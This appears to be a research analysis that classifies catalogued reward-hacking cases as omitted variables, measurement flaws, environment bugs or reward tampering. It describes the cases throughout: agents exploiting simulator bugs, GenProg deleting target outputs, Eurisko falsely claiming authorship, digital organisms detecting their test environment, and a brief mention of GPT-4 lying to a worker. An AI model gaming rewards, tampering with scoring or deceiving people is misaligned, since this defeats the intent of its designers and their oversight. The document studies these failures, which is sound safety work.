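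The order starts with what one can establish by inspecting the system, such as whether a program deleted a file or a creature slipped through a wall. What the designer meant to reward comes later because it usually has to be interpreted. The order also matches how engineers make repairs, since they have to fix a faulty simulator, like the one for landing aircraft, before a new reward term can help.

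But the answer would be yes to more than one question for many cases, and their classification then depends on which question comes first. One entry describes a simulated creature that was supposed to stick to the ceiling for as long as possible. Its score was its average height, and it found a bug in the physics engine that let it snap out of bounds. In the order above, this is an environment bug. If the third question came first, it would be a measurement flaw, since height rose and time on the ceiling presumably did not. If the question about unrewarded quantities came first, it could be classed as an omitted variable, on the grounds that the designer cared about the creature staying in the room, the score left this out, and a penalty for leaving would have prevented the result.

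The carbon atom example is just as hard to classify. According to the list, the search exploited an edge case in the physics model, which suggests an environment bug. Lehman and colleagues classify it under misspecified fitness functions. Both descriptions are accurate, because the physicists' energy model was both the simulated world and the source of the score.

The question about omitted variables comes last, so a case that could be put down to either omitted variables or another cause is counted under the other cause. A defender of the omitted-variable account could fairly object that this order biases the share of omitted-variable cases downward. Asking the question first seems worse, because almost any case can be redescribed as one of omitted variables, leaving almost none for the other causes. The objection is still a good reason not to rely on a single number.

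It's therefore worth answering all four questions for every entry, even after the first yes. A strict count includes only entries whose main cause is an omitted variable. A broad count also includes entries that have another main cause but where one can still name a missing variable, such as the ceiling creature. This broad count is close to what one would get by asking the fourth question first. Anyone who prefers a different order can re-sort the same records without rereading the papers.

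## Separating omitted variables from badly measured ones

Whether a case counts as an omitted variable or a measurement flaw depends on the third question: did the thing the designer meant to reward really increase? The cause can be an omitted variable only if it did. This answer affects the share of omitted variables more than any other, because a coder could identify some missing quantity in most measurement flaws.

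### Clear cases

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) bred land creatures for average ground velocity and got tall bodies that fell over. He writes that it can be necessary to stop land creatures from "generating high velocities by simply falling over", so he accepted that the velocities were high. A body whose centre of gravity drops by a height $h$ can reach a speed of about $\sqrt{2gh}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so a creature four times as tall can move about twice as fast by falling. The score did not penalize speed gained this way, so the cause is an omitted variable.

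Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a wargame tournament in which every entrant had a trillion credits to spend. It won two years in a row. According to Krakovna's list, it exploited the rules by, for example, buying a very large number of stationary, defenceless ships. This is close to a textbook example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, with the credits as the budget and every credit saved on engines and armour available for more ships. The case is an omitted variable because the victories were real and a rule requiring ships to be able to move would have excluded this fleet. It is arguably not gaming at all, since Lenat presumably wanted to win. It belongs on the list only if the intended goal is that of the rule writers, who expected recognizable warships, and the coder should record it that way.

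The robot hand, by contrast, held nothing in the clips that its judges preferred, so the flaw was in the measurement. Dharna and colleagues explain that the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The researchers could therefore address the problem by adding depth cues, without changing the goal.

The list's entry on goal classifiers is also a measurement flaw. A goal classifier is a network trained on examples to recognize when a task is finished, and its output serves as the reward. In this case, it classified the task as finished with complete certainty when it wasn't. A missing variable is hard to name here, because the examples were supposed to convey the whole goal and the network misclassified the scene.

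When an account reports a fix, the fix often helps to confirm the code. Whidden, whose story Dharna and colleagues include, trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent stayed in the first town, where the animated water and flowers kept producing screens that were new enough to earn the reward. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This fix made the existing measure less sensitive without adding a new term to the reward, which supports coding the case as a badly measured variable rather than an omitted one.

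### What a reward term stands for

A coder can easily ask the third question about the wrong thing. In specification gaming, by definition, the designer doesn't get the outcome she wanted. If the coder takes "the thing the designer meant to reward" to be that whole outcome, the answer is always that it failed to rise, and every case becomes a measurement flaw. For example, Sims wanted creatures that crawl or walk and got none, so the coder would conclude that velocity was a bad measure of walking. This reading makes the share of omitted variables zero by definition, just as the redescription objection would make it 100%.

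To separate the two causes, the coder takes the terms of the reward one at a time, writes down the quantity in the task that each term stands for, and asks whether that quantity rose. Sometimes the term is the quantity itself, as when Sims wanted fast creatures and rewarded velocity. Other terms are proxies. The robot hand was trained on people's preferences between clips, which stood for a grasp.

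One can distinguish the two by asking whether the designer would want more of the rewarded quantity if everything else she cares about stayed the same. She would want a walker to go faster, for example, but would gain nothing from a hand that looks more as if it is grasping. In the attribute model, the question is whether the rewarded quantity is one of the attributes that raise true utility.

### Five disputed cases

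Five entries on the list could reasonably be read either way. The table applies the rule to each, and its last column lists the variable, if any, that puts the case into the broad count.

| Case | Rewarded | What this stood for | Did that improve? | Main cause | Missing variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego brick | Height of a point on the brick | A grasped, lifted brick | No | Measurement flaw | Brick the right way up |
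| Boat race | Points in the game | Progress towards the finish | No | Measurement flaw | Finishing |
| Roomba | Speed and few bumper hits | Speed and few collisions | Speed yes, collisions presumably not | Measurement flaw | None |
| Sorting program | Output in order | Output in order | Yes | Omitted variable | Keeping the numbers |
| Pancake | Time off the ground | Not dropping the pancake | No | Measurement flaw | Return to the pan |

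#### The flipped brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Random movements almost never produce a stack, so in addition to the reward of 1 for stacking, they gave 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it. Their published definition counts the brick as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". While they were still designing these rewards, an agent flipped the brick over. Popov and colleagues blame a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". On their account, the reward was meant to detect a grasp but measured it badly, using the height of a point that could rise without one.

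Krakovna and colleagues start instead from the finished stack and list two conditions the reward left out. The red brick's top face has to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face has to line up with the top of the blue brick. A designer could have named both in advance, so calling them omitted variables doesn't just relabel the failure after the fact.

But only the missing orientation explains the flip. A reward that lacked only alignment would have produced a brick held up in the wrong place. Orientation matters because the height of the underside shows that a brick has been lifted only if the brick is the right way up, so calling orientation an omitted variable amounts to naming the condition under which the measure works. Nobody wants a high underside for its own sake, so the main cause is the measure, but the case also belongs in the broad count because the reward omitted orientation.

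#### The boat race

Most people understand the goal of the game CoastRunners as finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from the score alone. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each circle to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

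There is a good case that finishing the race was an omitted variable. The reward didn't include it, the boat stopped doing it, and a large enough bonus for it would have brought the boat out of the lagoon. The points were also measured correctly, since the boat did hit the targets.

OpenAI used the in-game score as a measure of racing, and racing did not improve. It reports having assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and having put the game into a benchmark of racing games for that reason. OpenAI's reason for using the score decides the case. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers on such games conventionally took the score as the reward, so its use alone would not show that anyone chose it as a measure of anything.

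If OpenAI had wanted only a high score for its own sake, an agent that outscores people by 20% would be a success and wouldn't belong on the list. To classify the example as an omitted variable, a coder has to assume that OpenAI wanted points and a finish as two separate things. That is possible, but it isn't how OpenAI describes the experiment.

#### The Roomba

The Roomba's owner wanted it to get around without bumping into things. He connected it to a neural network, rewarded speed and penalized contact with the bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back.

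The owner was already trying to penalize collisions, but his measure covered only half of the machine. Anyone who calls this an omission has to name the variable he omitted. Rear collisions do not qualify, because they are collisions. Adding the direction of travel would patch the problem, but someone who wants the machine to move around the furniture without hitting it has no reason to care about direction until he learns where the sensors are. Direction therefore fails the requirement that the designer could have named the variable when describing the task.

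The evidence is weak because the owner's short account gives no count of collisions. If the machine hit nothing while driving backwards, it did what he wanted.

#### The empty list

When MIT Lincoln Labs tried the repair program GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, and the tests scored an empty list as in order.

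To sort a list, a program has to output exactly the numbers that went in, and they have to be in order. The tests measured order correctly. A list of $n$ numbers has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that could be in the wrong order, and an empty list has none. Order also isn't a proxy for something else, because anyone who wants a sorted list wants its numbers in order. Most people probably think at first that the score rose without the thing it measured, because nothing got sorted, but the tests measured only the order of the output.

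The tests omit the second part, that no numbers go missing, though any programmer could have named it beforehand. The count of surviving numbers fell to zero, its lowest possible value, and a test for missing numbers would have rejected this repair. The case meets all four conditions of the strict test, so its category is "omitted variable". A coder who thinks "in order" has no meaning for an empty list will disagree, and no fact about the experiment would prove her wrong.

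#### The pancake

A simulated robot that was supposed to make pancakes earned reward for the time a pancake spent off the ground, and it learned to throw the pancake as high as possible. At first sight this fits Russell's description better than any of the other four. The time in the air was real, height had no term in the reward, and height went to an extreme. (A pancake thrown to a height $h$ above the pan takes $2\sqrt{2h/g}$ to come back down to the pan's level, so four times the height buys twice the time.)

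But a pancake lying in the pan is also off the ground, and the designer would presumably have been happy with that. Rewarding time off the ground makes sense if the goal is to keep the robot from dropping the pancake, and throwing it only delays the drop. This example is therefore coded as a measurement flaw, and for the broad count the missing variable is the pancake's return to the pan. This is the least certain of the five codes because it relies on guessing, from a one-line summary, what the designer wanted.

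In a list of 62 entries, reclassifying all four measurement flaws as omitted variables would raise the share under the strict count by 6.5 percentage points. Reclassifying the sorting program as a measurement flaw would lower it by 1.6 points.

### When the reward pays for a step on the way

The boat race also differs from the robot hand, even though both have the same code. The hand never grasped anything, but the boat did hit its targets. A boat hits targets on its way round the course, and it earned reward for this step as if it were the goal.

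*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyses this mistake in a world with three states. In the common state, the true reward is 0. Each time the agent tries to leave, it has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of reaching an intermediate state, where the true reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which is worth a large $M$ and leads straight back to the common state. The agent maximizes its average reward per step.

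With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ (values picked here to give definite numbers), the right policy is to keep moving, which earns

$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon} \approx 0.19$$

per step. Now let the designer reward the intermediate state with $M/20 = 1$ instead of −1, to encourage the agent. Moving on earns about 0.21 per step under this proxy, because the agent spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state, while staying put earns 1. The agent stays for good, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. With this proxy, staying wins whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1/19, however valuable the goal is.

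The paper defines the mistake in general terms. The value $V_*(s)$ of a state is, roughly, the reward that an ideal agent can expect to collect from there on, relative to its long-run average. A proxy conflates means and ends if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, where $r$ is the true reward. The paper proves that, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation above zero, the agent gets stuck in this way once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. The theorem covers only the three-state world. The paper argues less formally that the danger is greatest where the goal is hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit.

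That is a fair description of the boat race, which has one finish but targets that keep coming back. It also fits a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent stayed on the top rung of a ladder it had to pass on the way to a key. Its reward came from a model trained on human judgements, not from a written rule that rewarded ladders, and people tend to prefer a clip in which things are going well, even if the agent hasn't achieved anything yet.

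Dharna and colleagues add a first-hand example from StarCraft II. Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded teams of agents for damage to the enemy's health or shields. One of the game's races can regenerate its shields, so the agents repeatedly damaged enemy units and let them recover instead of eliminating them.

In the coding scheme, all of these are measurement flaws. The damage was real, but Samvelyan rewarded it because damage normally leads to victory, and victory did not become more likely. An omitted variable doesn't explain these cases well, because the reward often includes the goal already. In the three-state world, the proxy gives the goal its full value of $M$, and adding it again would change nothing. A better sensor wouldn't help either, and the designer has to stop rewarding the same progress repeatedly.

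The designer can do this by deleting the intermediate reward, which slows learning, or by changing its form. Krakovna and colleagues note that intermediate rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer assigns each state a number $\Phi$ for how far along the task it is, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. These differences add up to zero over a closed loop, so a circling boat would earn no net reward from them.

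Not every agent that stops at an intermediate step is gaming its reward. Popov and colleagues also had an agent that held on to its brick and would not stack it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it got the stacking reward. Under the published values, an agent that holds the brick for all 150 steps of a trial collects at most 37.5, while one that stacks the bricks within the first 50 steps gets 100 or more. If those values already applied, stacking was still the best policy and the agent had failed to find it, whereas the boat found a behaviour that earned more reward than racing.

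### Building the flaw in on purpose

With catalogued cases, the coder has to reconstruct what the designer wanted. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, avoided this problem by writing down both a true reward and a flawed proxy before training anything. They tested nine proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing for diabetes. They distinguish three kinds of flawed proxy: those that give the right quantities the wrong weights, those that use the wrong quantity to capture the intended concept, and those that measure the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

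They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and checked whether the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Parameter counts varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment. The last column below is this report's addition and applies the four questions to the five proxies that did harm.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? | Cause under the four questions |
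|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Unresolved |
| Traffic | Average velocity in place of commuting time | Concept | Yes | Measurement flaw |
| Traffic | Velocity monitored only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Measurement flaw |
| COVID | Too small a weight on health | Weights | No | |
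| COVID | Political cost ignored | Concept | Yes | Omitted variable |
| Riverraid | Too small a weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of total cost | Concept | Yes | Omitted variable |

The velocity proxy is a measurement flaw, because the designer meant to reduce commuting time and used average velocity as a reasonable measure of it. The agent controlled some of the cars, including those trying to join a motorway from a side road. Small models let these cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Large models stopped them on the ramp, so the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake. Average velocity rose, but so did average commuting time, because the people on the ramp never got anywhere. Restricted scope is also a measurement flaw, because the proxy measures the right variable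 in only part of the relevant area, just as the Roomba's bumpers measured collisions at only one end.

In the COVID simulation, the agent tightened or loosened social distancing day by day. Larger models tightened it earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The proxy was meant to improve both, and both really did improve. But the political cost rose because the models imposed strict rules while people could see few signs of an epidemic, and the proxy had no term for that cost.

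Pan and colleagues classify both the health official's proxy and the traffic engineer's use of velocity as rewards that capture the wrong concept. This category suits a study of whether flawed rewards do harm, but it is too broad for choosing a repair. The health official has to add a missing cost, while the traffic engineer has to replace a bad measure.

The insulin proxy is similar to the political one. Larger models lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the paper's prices, an emergency visit costs \$1,350 and a unit of insulin \$0.32, so the extra insulin saves money only if preventing one visit takes fewer than about 4,200 units. It took more, so a patient who cares about total cost was worse off. Neither this result nor the political one fully meets the strict test, because the experiments show that the omitted cost rose but not that it rose as far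 as it could.

Two of the five harmful proxies are therefore omissions, but we can't use this to estimate the proportion of omissions in the catalogue, because the experimenters chose which flaws to build. The 2026 cleaning gridworld has the same limitation, since the gap between its two rewards is also deliberate. The experiments do show that omissions and bad measures can each lower the true reward under otherwise similar training.

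A measure can be at fault even if it normally goes along with the intended quantity, so a coder can't use correlation to rule it out. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs for each of several trained agents. The correlation was clearly positive in most of the cases where the true reward fell. In the four environments tested, only the velocity proxy at the merge had a negative correlation.

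### Wrong weights

The proxy with too small a penalty for lane changes fits neither of this section's two causes. Its reward includes lane changes and the simulator counts them correctly, but the designer gave them too little weight relative to commuting time. The restaurant example by Cross and colleagues has the same fault, despite its accurate data on meals and customer satisfaction.

When a proxy includes the right variables but weights them wrongly, the answer to all four questions is "no". The agent did not tamper with the reward or exploit a bug, the quantities it was meant to improve did improve on balance under the proxy's weights, and the proxy did reward the one that got worse. The scheme therefore lists the case as unresolved, with the note "wrong weights", and leaves it out of both the strict and broad counts because no variable is missing.

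One can object that an omitted variable is just a variable with a weight of zero, so the line between the two is artificial. The recommendation example bears this out. Let the proxy be revenue plus engagement plus $w$ times the sum of diversity and well-being, where the correct value of $w$ is 1. With squares that add up to at most 100, the best state for this proxy is proportional to the weights, and the true utility there is

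$$10\sqrt{2}\;\frac{1+w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}.$$

The designer's utility is 20 at $w = 1$ and still 19.0 at $w = 0.5$. It falls below her starting utility of 16 only if $w$ is less than one seventh. At $w = 0.01$ it is 14.3, almost the same as the 14.1 she gets when the variable is omitted completely.

So a very small weight does the same damage as an omission, and anyone who wants to count such cases together can use the note to find them. They are still worth separating because omissions are harder to fix. A designer who has the wrong weight already measures the variable and only has to change a number, but one who left the variable out must first think of it and then find a way to measure it, which may be most of the work for something like community well-being.

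The formula also suggests that moderately wrong weights should do little harm, and the experiments by Pan and colleagues partly support this. For three of their four proxies with wrong weights, the true reward did not fall as the models grew. But when they trained an agent for longer on one of these three, the Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose and then fell.

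## Separating environment bugs from tampering with the reward

In most of the cases so far, the simulator or game worked as its builders intended and the system didn't tamper with the scoring. The other two causes, environment bugs and reward tampering, are easy to confuse because the simulated world and the scoring are both code, and sometimes the same code.

### How environment bugs work

Robert Feldt's 1997 aircraft-landing simulation, described by Lehman and colleagues, shows how small an environment bug can be. An incoming aircraft hooks onto a cable, and an evolved program brakes it by applying pressure to two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Computers store many numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a value that is too large can roll over to zero. (A 16-bit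 counter, for example, goes from 65,535 to 0.) The programs produced so much force that the calculated force on the hook sometimes rolled over to zero. The simulation rewarded low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot, so a force of zero earned a perfect score.

Other bugs arise because a simulator computes motion in short time steps. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells, in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution pared the bodies down to a few cells. The steps then became so long that the lowest cells sank into the floor between one collision check and the next, and the physics engine pushed them out again. If that push grows with depth as a spring's does, a cell that sinks at speed $v$ during a step of length $\Delta t$ gains an energy of up to

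$$\tfrac{1}{2}k\,(v\,\Delta t)^2,$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the spring. Doubling the step quadruples this free energy. The creatures vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground until the researchers increased the damping, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its steps.

Sims's swimming creatures exploited an error in how the simulator handled time steps, with no floor contact involved. The simulator used Euler's method, which treats speed and acceleration as constant during each step. For a body part that swings like a weight on a spring, this multiplies the energy by $1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2$ at every step, where $\omega$ measures how fast the part swings. The error is negligible in slow motion, but a part that swings ten times as fast has a hundred times the percentage gain in energy per step. Evolution produced creatures that twitched small body parts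 to swim at high speed.

An environment can also include other programs. In a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board, one evolved player opened with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the match.

In other cases, the physics is fine but the data reveal the answer. In the mushroom experiment, food and poison alternated, so a network only had to reverse its response to the last reward. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Krakovna's list similarly includes an evolved image classifier that inferred the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. Both count as environment bugs here because the builders did not intend the order or location of the data to carry information.

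#### Fireballs that vanish

The environment may itself be a neural network, with errors that no programmer wrote. Ha and Schmidhuber describe such a case in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained one network to compress the frames of the video game Doom and another, called M, to predict what would happen next. A small controller then learned to play entirely inside M's predictions, where it had to avoid monsters' fireballs.

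In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. Real Doom has no such moves. The controller had reached situations far from M's training data, where M's predictions were wrong. The controller also received M's internal states as input, which the researchers, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

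Ha and Schmidhuber controlled the randomness of M's predictions with a temperature setting, $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the monsters did not shoot, whatever the controller did. Controllers trained at this setting usually got a perfect score of 2100 in the simulation but did worse than random play in the real game. It is hard to say that they exploited anything, since any behaviour would have scored well. Raising the temperature made the fireballs less predictable, and according to *World Models* (2018) this helped prevent the controller from taking advantage of M's flaws, although it sometimes died through bad luck. The repair added noise to the simulated world without correcting the particular error.

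### Sorting cases by their repair

Dharna and colleagues split their stories of reward hacking into two groups by what usually fixes them. In one group the designer has to revise a flawed reward, and in the other she has to repair or restrict an environment that has bugs or missing constraints. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment define a task together.

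Dharna and colleagues use OpenAI's hide-and-seek game as their test case. To stop the hiders from running away forever, OpenAI's researchers put walls around a playing field that originally had no edges. They also penalized agents for how far they strayed outside it, presumably in case the agents got past the walls. Dharna and colleagues write that the example could easily have gone in the reward group, and that they put it in the environment group because the researchers had changed both the environment and the reward.

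The game's other exploits are easier to classify. Agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, which forced the ramps through the wall. Both exploits depend on faults in the simulated physics.

Sorting examples by repair has the advantage that repairs are observable. Two coders may disagree about what a designer wanted, but they can both read that her repair was to build a wall. The drawback is that an engineer's choice of repair also depends on what was convenient.

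Dharna and colleagues give a good example from StarCraft II, told by Jakob Foerster. His team's agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them, and StarCraft's fairly competent built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The agents' rewards were rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in. Dharna and colleagues note that if the researchers had penalized the agents for the handover instead, the example would have gone in the reward group. The behaviour and its cause would have been the same.

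Sometimes a fix changes neither the reward nor the environment. OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent that had first learned from videos of people playing. The agent learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory so quickly that the item appeared there without being crafted, and the reward function counted it as obtained. This behaviour did not occur when the researchers started from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games. The glitch was still in the game and the reward function still counted items obtained through it, so the fix is little evidence of which was at fault.

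A first repair can also point to the wrong cause. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to recognize them and stop replicating. Ofria then randomized the inputs, as one would to fix a leak. The organisms responded by evolving to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, so a faster mutant could still pass by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. That fix suggests the cause was a measurement flaw, because even with random inputs, one test was a poor measure of how fast an organism would replicate afterwards.

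The environment group also includes more than environment bugs. Only three of its six stories (hide-and-seek, the fireballs and the StarCraft handover) clearly involve the environment behaving in unintended ways. The evolved radio is more plausibly a measurement flaw, and GPT-4's lie to the hired worker probably isn't gaming at all. In the sixth story, researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when a simulated humanoid fell. The humanoid learned to glide along on its hips with its feet in the air, but nothing in the account suggests a particular fault in the physics.

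It seems better to treat the reported repair as evidence and ask which repairs would have worked. For the aircraft, only correcting the arithmetic would have helped. For the runaway hiders, either the walls or a large enough penalty would probably have been enough. The hiders really stayed hidden, ordinary physics let them run, and their distance from the field became extreme without affecting their reward. On that reading, the main cause is an omitted variable. The evidence is imperfect because there is no report that the researchers tried the penalty alone, and a coder who thinks they forgot the walls could still call the endless field a bug.

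### Is a false assumption an omission?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a simulator bug is a symptom of a more general problem, "a failure of abstraction that can be exploited by the agent". In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designer had assumed something false about the simulator's physics. They use "task specification" to include the training environment as well as the rewards, so a false assumption about the environment makes the specification wrong. Designers rarely state these assumptions. More often the detail never occurred to them, and such oversights become more likely as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider everything.

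This sounds a lot like Russell's warning about quantities that nobody thought to mention. If an unstated assumption counts as an omission, the omitted-variable account covers every environment bug.

An omitted variable is an outcome that the designer values but does not reward. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, leaving it out makes the proxy utility $\tilde U$ incomplete. A false assumption about physics is a mistake about which outcomes are possible, so it is an error in the model's constraint $C$.

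Feldt's mistake was of the second kind, because he was wrong about what the simulator would do with a very large number. Even if he had rewarded everything he cared about in a landing, the overflow would still have given the most violent braking a perfect score.

The sliding robot is harder to classify, because a reward term for taking steps might have stopped it. A designer could have specified walking in advance, so the case belongs in the broad count. Its main cause is still the physics bug, which would remain exploitable even with that term added.

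Omissions and simulator bugs also call for different work. A designer can find omissions by asking people what else matters to them, but she has to test the simulator to learn that a creature can sink through the floor. Optimization is good at finding such bugs. Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt's accident gave him ideas about using evolution to find software bugs, which became important early work in search-based software engineering.

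### What counts as tampering

Looking back on her list in 2019, Krakovna proposed that reward gaming happens when the reward function is designed incorrectly, and reward tampering when it is implemented incorrectly or embedded in the environment. The boat race is gaming because the score function itself was wrong. She counted a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert as tampering.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) report the Q\*bert case first-hand in *Back to Basics*. They evolved a network that chose joystick movements from the screen image. It completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level, but the platforms began to blink and the agent quickly gained close to a million points. The previous record was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. In 22 of 30 evaluation runs, the same network scored low, so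 the average was only about 263,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved this way.

Krakovna also wrote in 2019 that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because agents at the time could take too few kinds of action. She thought gaining such control would be qualitatively different from exploiting implementation bugs. So by her definition the list already contained tampering, but not the kind people usually fear.

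Other definitions draw the line elsewhere or not at all. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) use "reward gaming" for both introducing errors into a reward function and exploiting existing ones. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) distinguish gaming, in which the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, from tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The agent could tamper with the human feedback, the observation on which the reward depends, the code, or the memory location that holds the reward. The researchers expect gaming to require a more accurate reward and tampering to require more secure software and hardware.

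Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They point to an earlier mathematical model by Everitt and others that distinguishes corrupted from uncorrupted rewards. These correspond exactly to the proxy and true rewards, respectively, so the same model covers tampering and every other kind of hacking. The model is useful for proving general results, but a coder can't use it to sort cases because it describes them all in the same way.

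#### The narrower definition

The definition of tampering used here is close to the 2018 one, and it is easiest to state in symbols. When the system takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the environment moves to a new state, and a scoring process $f$ turns that state into a reward:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), \qquad r_{t+1} = f(s_{t+1}).$$

With an environment bug, $T$ does something its builder did not intend. With a measurement flaw, $f$ gives a high reward even though the quantity it is meant to measure has not risen. With tampering, the system changes the code, record, sensor or reference data that $f$ uses, which replaces $f$ with a different process.

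$T$ and $f$ may share code. M had to both predict the fireballs and detect whether one had killed the player, so the same network supplied the game and the information for its score. The vanishing fireballs are still not a case of tampering, because the controller steered M into states where its predictions were wrong but did not change the rule for scoring those states. Similarly, the aircraft's force calculation affected both the simulation and the score, but no evolved program changed it.

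The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera was not tampering with the reward either, because it changed what was in the picture without altering the camera or the judges' instructions. It would have been tampering if it had turned the camera away.

The kind of action a system takes doesn't determine whether a case is an environment bug or tampering. Leike and colleagues (2018) mention that a player of Super Mario World can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory program a higher score for itself. It would be using a bug in $T$ to change $f$. The coder asks about tampering first, so this counts as tampering even though the agent would only be pressing the game's buttons. Leike and colleagues called such examples "somewhat contrived" at the time.

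The category is still needed even if the designer includes the scoring equipment in the state, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. Some code has to compute the penalty for tampering, and the system must not be able to change that code, so the designer still needs the secure software that Leike and colleagues (2018) recommend.

#### Three cases under the definitions

| Case | Is the reward wrongly implemented or embedded in the environment? | Did the system change the scoring process? | Main cause here |
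|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert's blinking platforms | Yes | Unknown | Environment bug |
| GenProg's deleted file | Yes | Yes | Reward tampering |
| Eurisko's authorship credit | Yes | Yes | Reward tampering |

Whether the Q\*bert agent changed $f$ depends on what went wrong inside the game. It did if its jumps corrupted the memory that held the scoring rules, but not if the game got stuck between two levels and kept awarding points. Nobody has reported which happened, so the coder writes "unknown" for tampering and "yes" for unintended behaviour of the game, which makes this an environment bug. Lehman and colleagues also put it in their chapter on bugs.

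Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe another Q\*bert trick, in which the agent repeatedly jumped off the platform so that an enemy would follow it and die. They write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points to win it back. If so, the rules worked as written, and the question is whether the score measured progress in the game. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that the game failed to count the lost life because of a known bug. Someone classifying this example would assign it a different cause depending on which description they used.

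The deleted file is the clearest case of tampering of the three. One of GenProg's candidate programs deleted the target outputs, and the test function happened to give full marks when they were missing. Lehman and colleagues list the case under misspecified fitness functions, and a test function that failed safely would have prevented it. But the candidate did alter the reference data, which is all that the narrower definition requires. It did not control its reward in Krakovna's sense, because it could not choose its score.

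GenProg's other exploits did not tamper with the scoring process. When one project limited how much processor time a program could use, evolution produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping uses no processor time, so the time was measured correctly, but the limit never stopped these programs.

Krakovna's list has another entry for Eurisko, the program that also designed war fleets, in which it gained points by falsely listing itself as the author of high-value items. If the points depended on the record of authorship, Eurisko tampered with its reward by falsifying a record used to compute it. This classification is less certain than GenProg's because it relies heavily on a one-line description. If Eurisko was supposed to fill in the authors itself, one could argue that it misused an ordinary permission and that authorship was a poor measure of merit.

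### How the wider definition changes the count

Under Krakovna's 2019 definition, the Q\*bert case moves from environment bugs to tampering. The aircraft case probably moves too, because the faulty force calculation was part of how the score worked. In a list of 62 cases, moving one case shifts 1.6 percentage points from one cause to the other.

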